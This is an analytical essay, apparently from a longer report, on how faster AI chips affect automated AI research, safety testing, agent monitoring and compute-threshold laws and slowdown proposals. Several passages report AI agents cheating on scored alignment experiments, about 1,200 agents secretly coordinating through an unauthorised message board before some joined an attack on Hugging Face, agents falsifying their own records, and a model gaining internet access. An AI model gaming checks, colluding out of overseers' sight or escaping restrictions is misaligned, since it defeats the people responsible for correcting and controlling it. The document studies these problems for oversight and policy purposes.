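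Agents also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If that share keeps growing, a smaller share will be left for the experiments the agents propose.

People also remain a bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it. Amdahl's law applies again here, because faster chips don't speed up human review.

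### What faster inference adds

Faster inference lets an agent read, write and plan more in a day. How much this speeds up research depends on how long the agent waits for experiments. Suppose an agent works for 10 hours and then runs a 24-hour experiment, so one cycle takes 34 hours. Under favourable conditions, a Rubin chip can generate text 11.5 times as fast as an H100, which would cut the agent's 10 hours of work to 52 minutes. The cycle would still take almost 25 hours, so research would run only 1.4 times as fast.

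The experiment could also run on the new chips. If they trained models 6 times as fast, the experiment would take 4 hours, and the whole cycle would be 7 times as fast. But developers tend to use faster chips for bigger models, and experiments have to grow with the models to remain informative. If the experiment becomes 6 times as large, it takes 24 hours again, and the cycle is again only 1.4 times as fast.

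An agent can also use the extra speed to choose its experiments more carefully. With 11.5 times as many tokens in the same 10 hours, it could compare more designs, look for errors and drop weak ideas before using any training compute. If one experiment in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the company would need half as many experiments for each success. This is how labour can replace compute, and it's the main reason to expect σ to be above zero. Nobody has published a measurement of how much careful thought can reduce the number of experiments a frontier company needs.

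### Kernels, circuits and chip layouts

AI systems can also help companies get more computing out of their hardware. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel (a small program that runs a single operation on the chip) 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main model, by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so speeding up that kernel alone could not have saved more than that.

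AlphaEvolve also improved how Google schedules jobs in its data centres. According to Google Cloud, this recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. At Google's size that is a lot of chips, but chips improve by about 36% a year, which adds 0.7% in about 8 days. AlphaEvolve would have to find dozens of such savings every year to match hardware progress. Some kinds of savings will also run out, since a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

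AlphaEvolve has also helped design new chips. In 2025 it proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers included the change in an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still gave correct results. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. In two days it found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

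Google's older system, AlphaChip, has a more disputed record. It uses reinforcement learning to place the large blocks of a chip, which affects wire length and power use. In 2021 its developers reported in Nature that in under six hours it could produce a layout at least as good as one that took human experts months. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs.

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's AlphaChip method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older technique, often did better. Google replied that the researchers had not trained the system on earlier chips first, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. These differences may explain the poor results, but outsiders can't repeat Google's own tests because its TPU designs are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests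 that the tool is useful to the company, though the evidence that it beats the best alternatives is weaker.

### How long it takes to make a chip

Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to test, manufacture and install. If AI made the design stage ten times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to 14.4, so new chips would arrive 2.5 times as fast. Design would then take only 2.4 months, so speeding it up further could save at most that much.

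Chip manufacturing is slow even when the factory already exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated in 2021 that a silicon wafer spends about 12 weeks in the factory on average, and up to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing take about 6 more weeks. If the first chips have a serious fault, the designers have to correct it and send new wafers through much of the process again. AI might save more time by catching more faults in simulation than by drawing the layout faster.

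New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Better chip designs also don't relieve the shortage of memory and packaging.

Automated research could therefore affect algorithms long before it affects the supply of hardware. A company can test a new training method within days, while a factory ordered in response to today's shortage may not produce anything until 2030. If σ is close to 1 or higher, algorithms could improve a great deal before the first extra chips arrive, but if σ is low, the shortage of chips will limit the early gains from automated research until then.

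## Whether safety testing and oversight can keep up

When AI development speeds up, safety work has to speed up too or cover less of each new model. Faster chips speed up only the part of that work that depends on computing time, so a company that wants an outside expert's opinion still has to wait for the expert.

| Kind of safety work | What takes the time | Effect of a chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
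| Automated tests | Models generating answers | Nearly halves the running time |
| Monitoring AI agents | A second model reading what the agents do | Roughly halves the chip time |
| Automated alignment research | AI agents training and testing small models | Allows up to twice as many experiments |
| Human red-teaming | People looking for ways round a model's safeguards | Small |
| Laboratory trials | People learning and carrying out experiments | None |
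| Outside review | Agreements on access, interviews, writing | Small |
| Company decisions and laws | Meetings, hearings, votes | None |

Many jobs take both machine time and human time. When METR runs a time-horizon evaluation, for example, software flags the runs in which a model may have cheated, and then several people check them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine automated tests with red-teaming, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In November 2026 Anthropic criticised tests that ask a single question, because a model may answer the first question safely and still give dangerous help later in the conversation. Faster chips make long test conversations cheaper to run, but people still have to work out which ones to test.

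### Automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe its progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers", because the field has more promising ideas than people to test them. If AI agents can test the ideas, compute becomes the main limit on progress.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent repeated the same steps:

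1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. It wrote a short paper describing a training method, before seeing any result.
3. A second AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200.
5. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the result.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

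share = (score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which made it hard to win by doing well on just one. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 10% would score 40%, and one that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

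The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a method. Their methods covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans 20%.

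The comparison strongly favours the agents, who saw their scores and could keep improving their methods, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They called the first version of the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is more cautious.

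Running Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Excluding the H200s, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. At 150 methods in 48 hours, each agent spent about 1.6 hours per method, including 30 minutes of training. Most of the rest presumably went to reading, writing and scoring, which also run largely on AI chips, so faster chips could speed up nearly the whole process.

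In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose its data. The released model could be better in ways this audit doesn't measure.

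Chen and colleagues detected agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and some disguised a forbidden method. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate doesn't show that the same checks would catch agents that tried harder.

The approach also depends on quick feedback. Each agent tested about 30 methods in two days. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, testing 30 methods one after another would take three months. Faster inference would shorten this only if the model spent those days generating text rather than waiting for tools. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

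For research that no benchmark can score, people have to judge whether the work is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give four reasons why they might miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers overlook.
- AI mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know to look for.
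- Some AI arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.
- Agents that share parameters and training data may all make the same mistake.

The last reason weakens the case for running more agents, because a thousand copies of a model that agree on a result may provide little more assurance than one.

### Tests that take months

Researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory to find out whether a chatbot can help them do the work there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial, run from June to August 2025. Both groups had little experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale that covered skills such as pipetting and cell culture.

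The paper came out in February 2026. By the end of that month, METR had published time horizons for eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A company deciding then whether to release a new model could only guess how well the trial's findings still applied.

Tests on a screen are faster than laboratory trials because nobody has to wait for an experiment, and researchers can repeat them much more easily for each new model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners using language models got just over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On one long-answer test in virology, the models didn't help. But a correct answer on a screen doesn't show that a beginner could carry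 out the procedure by hand.

Even when tests are fully automated, people have to create them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a skilled person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. That March it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The larger set had reached its limit within about two months. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so its November estimate of about a working week presumably required new tasks or another method.

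To find out how long a task takes people, METR usually pays skilled professionals to do it. It can time many tasks at once by hiring more people, but a month-long task still takes a month to time. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would rise from one month to four months in eight months. Timing a four-month task would then take as long as the next doubling. METR already relies on experts' estimates for some tasks, which is faster but less certain.

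### How long testers get

Competition can cut testing time regardless of how much time the work needs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its newest models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days allowed for o3 with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. The account came from eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some of them said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. Faster chips might have shortened the automated tests, but they don't explain why human testers got less time.

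OpenAI now says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases. It has also started to bring in outside assessors for longer periods. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

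Limits on access could slow these reviews. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four outside organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

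A fixed waiting period would protect testing time from competition. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers register each version of a powerful new model with an auditor, then wait before using it internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to appear. Since the wait is in calendar days, a developer with faster chips could run more tests but couldn't shorten the wait.

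How much models improve during a test or review depends on its length and on the doubling time:

growth in time horizon = 2^(length ÷ doubling time)

The table uses doubling times of four months, which is close to recent estimates, and seven months, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for the period since 2019.

| Process | Length | Growth at 4 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
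|---|---|---|---|
| METR evaluation | 2 weeks | 1.1× | 1.05× |
| Six-week safety test | 6 weeks | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| Apollo's assessment | 4 months | 2× | 1.5× |
| Biology trial, from start to publication | 8 months | 4× | 2.2× |
| Law that takes two years to pass | 24 months | 64× | 11× |

At the faster rate, a six-week test lasts about a third of a doubling period, while the law takes six doubling periods. The test results remain valid for the model the company tested. Growth matters more when people have to apply old results to new models, as they do with slow trials and laws.

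Chips cause only part of this growth. By the earlier estimates, progress would be 11% to 25% slower if chips stopped improving. A four-month doubling time would then become 4.5 to 5.3 months, and there would be about five doublings instead of six in the two years it takes to pass the law. Lawmakers would still be writing rules for models far less capable than those in use when the law passed.

### Watching faster agents

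Faster inference also makes it harder to supervise agents while they work. Suppose an agent generates 500 tokens for each action and then waits one second for a tool. At the H100's maximum of 112 tokens per second for a 30-billion-parameter model, the agent takes 11 actions a minute. At Rubin's 1,280 tokens per second, it takes 43. A person who needs ten seconds to read each action can check only six a minute, so even one agent on an H100 is too fast for them to check every action. Faster chips also allow a company to run more agents at once.

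Overseeing a large group of agents can involve monitoring communication between them, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had started communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

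A person reading one message a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read all the messages. An AI monitor could easily keep up with the average of ten messages a minute. The agents had also used the board for more than two days before the attack began, so slow monitoring was probably not the main problem. The incident showed that isolating agents was not enough on its own. OpenAI has since acknowledged this and now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

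Understanding the incident afterwards was slow and expensive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI analyzing about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents had done. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained short passages that the agents being investigated had successfully falsified, so a monitor that trusts such records can miss what happened.

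Stopping agents quickly matters more when they act faster. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked each session only after it had ended, too late to prevent any harm done during the session. In November the company introduced Control Room, which can halt a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model may continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop it. In that time, 700 agents like those in the example could take about 4,500 more actions on H100s, or nearly 18,000 on Rubin chips. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, but it would still need time to notice a problem and decide what to do.

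### What monitoring costs

The best reply to these concerns is that cheap compute also buys more monitoring. If a second model reads everything an agent writes, the extra cost is roughly:

monitoring overhead = (monitor's size ÷ agent's size) × (cost of reading a token ÷ cost of writing one) × (number of times the monitor reads each token)

If reading a token takes a fifth as much compute as writing one, a monitor as large as the agent adds 20% to the agent's compute by reading its output once, and a monitor a tenth of the size adds 2%. These figures leave out any reasoning the monitor does before it reaches a verdict.

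OpenAI announced broader monitoring of its models' reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed during development. For a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year, a 20% overhead equals about six weeks of growth. This is a one-time delay as long as the percentage stays the same.

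Faster chips shouldn't raise the percentage overhead of monitoring, because they speed up the monitor as well as the agent. They may even lower it, because the monitor mainly reads and the agent mainly writes. Arithmetic speed, which limits reading, has risen more than memory bandwidth, which limits writing. If reading sped up 8.8-fold and writing 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin, a 20% overhead would fall to about 13%.

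Faster chips don't make human review cheaper in the same way. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand. If each flagged case takes a person five minutes, the company needs about 10 full-time reviewers. Replacing H100s with the same number of Rubin chips could raise the agents' output 17.7-fold, as in the earlier example with many users. The company would then need about 180 reviewers, unless it flagged fewer cases or used AI to review most of them. Flagging fewer cases could let more real problems through, and an AI reviewer might share the monitor's blind spots.

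## Laws and proposals that use computing power to set the pace

A law that takes two years to pass can still cover models that don't exist yet if it identifies them by training compute, which developers can estimate before a run begins. The European Union, California and New York have therefore set compute thresholds.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
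| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
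| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, register with a state office, report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws forbids a large training run. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this. California and New York place their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A 2023 US executive order set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

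Laws and proposals differ on which FLOP count towards the total. The EU Act's recitals include the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. That advice is outdated because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and counting only pretraining could miss a large share of the total.

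### How many models will cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above each threshold. They projected the world's AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

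| Training compute | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Only four known models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, but the EU's rule now covers dozens. The medians are probably too low because the forecast uses a database of notable models. But the EU doesn't regulate models sold only in China, and it may not count image generators as general-purpose AI.

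When Kumar and Manning ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval. But they had fitted the model to data from those years, so this is a weaker check than a correct prediction would be.

Better chips have only a modest effect on these numbers. Kumar and Manning assume that AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, giving most weight to Dean's forecast. They take that forecast to mean that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year and their number grows 1.35-fold, but Dean forecasts 1.35 for efficiency and 1.65 for number. If chips improved half as fast from the end of 2024, the world would reach the compute level behind the 2028 counts about ten months later with Kumar and Manning's figures, or about six months later with Dean's.

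### What faster chips do to a fixed threshold

The work needed to reach a threshold is the same on any chip, but the chip-hours are not:

chip-hours = threshold ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, H100s take 69 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The last two columns show how many chips a developer would need to cross each threshold in 100 days.

| Chip and format | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP |
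|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 17 million | 7,200 | 720 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4 million | 1,650 | 165 |

Three racks of 72 Rubin chips each could therefore cross the EU's threshold in 100 days. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that much hardware, and the drafters probably didn't have either in mind.

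The number format accounts for about half of the 17-fold drop in chip-hours, measured on a logarithmic scale. The thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, whereas US export rules multiply each operation by its number of bits. If the thresholds did the same, the 8-bit run on Rubin would need twice as many operations to cross them, which would take about 8 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, the H100 run would cost about $140 million. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $19 million after five years. The cost won't fall smoothly, since rents for older chips rose in 2026.

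Faster chips make a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP cover more developers than intended. Better algorithms can bring a dangerous model below the threshold by reducing the operations needed to train it, but faster chips cannot, because the threshold counts operations regardless of hardware.

### Capable models below the threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take only 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later, and the new model would fall outside the Californian and New York laws. If it falls tenfold a year, this would happen in one year. DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of even the EU's threshold.

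Sara Hooker made this objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her paper as saying that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

Developers can also add capability after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a model below the threshold may match one above it if its operator lets it reason for longer. By the exchange rate in one of *GATE*'s examples, 100 times as much inference compute would make a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP equivalent to one trained on 10²⁶. But according to Ord, a model as weak as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. The law can't easily add inference compute to the training total,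 because the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes heavy inference as one of several loopholes. Another is distillation, which can produce a capable small model that stays under the compute threshold.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these points but reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their scheme, regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine. The safeguards a model needs then depend on the results of tests on the model itself. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold would face some paperwork and testing.

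They favour compute for this job mainly because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Capability tests track risk better, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also argue that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable criteria until governments can test models well themselves.

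This defence works for registration and reporting, which is most of what the three laws require. It works less well against the escape problem, because a capable model that the filter misses is never sent for testing. The EU can partly remedy this by using its power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is also unclear whether a threshold should be raised or lowered over time, because, as Heim and Koessler note, cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. However, if training compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises tenfold in about 17 months, and by then a new model as large as today's biggest would need no review.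 That is a flaw if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself.

### Proposals to slow development

Other proposals would limit the speed of development directly. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and the idea spread under that name. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published the following month, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

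In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. He followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

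Two of his five principles concern speed. One would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model could be used to help improve future models. The other would let the authorities block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept pace, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The remaining three cover risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators.

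A waiting period has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because faster chips can't weaken it. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait allows six, however fast the hardware. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. But a waiting period limits only the number of generations, and a developer with more compute could make a larger advance in each one.

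Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure in November: perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a set score until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's own scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for its latest models. Ordinary perplexity can't be lower than 1, so OpenAI has presumably rescaled it.

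A perplexity limit would answer Hooker's main objection, since better pretraining methods lower perplexity just as extra compute does. It wouldn't answer Ord's, because Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques, which have produced many of the recent gains, can raise ability without changing perplexity. Companies would also have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki didn't propose an initial limit, and no company has bound itself to a perplexity limit.

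### Limits on the chips themselves

The nonprofit MIRI wants much stricter rules. Its draft treaty, published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs above 10²² under supervision. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a group at that limit would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

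Faster chips make such a rule harder to enforce, because less hardware is needed to exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, while just two Rubin chips exceed the limit at 8-bit precision. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since progress there would make every FLOP limit too loose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes letting regulators quickly revise the thresholds that trigger a pause.

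Inspectors would need to know where chips are and what they are being used for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for governing compute on the grounds that large sites are detectable, suppliers can withhold chips, officials can count them, and few companies make them.

Features built into a chip could help inspectors check where it is and what it is doing. To check its location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing in 2023, in which they occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's parameters during training. The developer would give inspectors a record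 of the run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints match.

Most chips already in use lack such features, but rapid growth in computing capacity helps inspectors by shrinking those chips' share of the total. Total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so chips sold over the next twelve months would make up about 70% of capacity at the end of that period. The older chips would still leave a serious gap, because the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could carry out hundreds of 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

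### Who opposes a slowdown

According to InfoCom, Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. His administration prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its promises could endanger the public.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the claim that a slowdown would give China the lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. When American companies delay a release, Chinese companies have less to copy, so the gap may not shrink. Limits on American compute would reduce the lead, but by less than people tend to assume. By Ho and colleagues' formula, halving a developer's compute sets it back about two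 and a half months.

Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" in the industry outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that the plan relies on a regulator that nobody controls and that large companies would write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The concern about large companies is reasonable, though a revenue test like California's would spare most small firms. Google has kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 versions between mid-October and 18 November.

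Others think Amodei asks for too little. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown was genuine.

The November elections somewhat changed the odds of a binding federal limit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Both are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so such a limit would still require Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

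### The hardware-overhang argument

Some critics say that a pause in training could make AI more dangerous. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and when it ended, developers would use all of them at once and AI capability would increase suddenly. OpenAI used a version of this hardware-overhang argument in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* to favour developing AGI sooner.

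The argument assumes that chip production continues, that developers can quickly turn the extra chips to training, and that more compute yields much better models. The first assumption is plausible for a pause in training alone, because demand for inference is growing faster than supply. For the third, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) supplies a convenient growth rate. It assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so compute grows 8-fold in 18 months and 64-fold in 36. Ho and colleagues' formula converts that growth into months of ordinary progress:

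| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Jump from extra compute | Part due to faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4× | 5 months of progress | 1 month |
| 18 months | 8× | 8 months | 2 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 15 months | 3 months |

Capability would probably jump after a pause, but by less than the progress the pause prevented. After a year's pause, developers would make up about five months of lost progress and remain seven months behind where they would have been. If research on algorithms continued during the pause, they might recover nearly all of the lost progress. Capability would rise above its old trend only if the pause somehow led to more chips or faster research.

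Faster chips account for about a fifth of the jump, and the increase in the number of chips accounts for most of the rest. A treaty that also limited chip production, or moved chips to monitored sites as MIRI proposes, would remove much of the problem.

The second assumption is less certain. Developers need months to complete a very large training run, and they usually test their methods at intermediate sizes first. But they already have a lot of compute they could shift to larger runs, since final training runs probably used only about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

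The better version of the argument is that testers and the public would get a model five months ahead of the last one, with no chance to learn from the versions in between. A government could make the jump smaller by lifting the limit in stages, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double every few months. Companies might not accept that after a long pause.

### The pauses of 2026

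OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back training. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and said that the new security measures came at "great cost".

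OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

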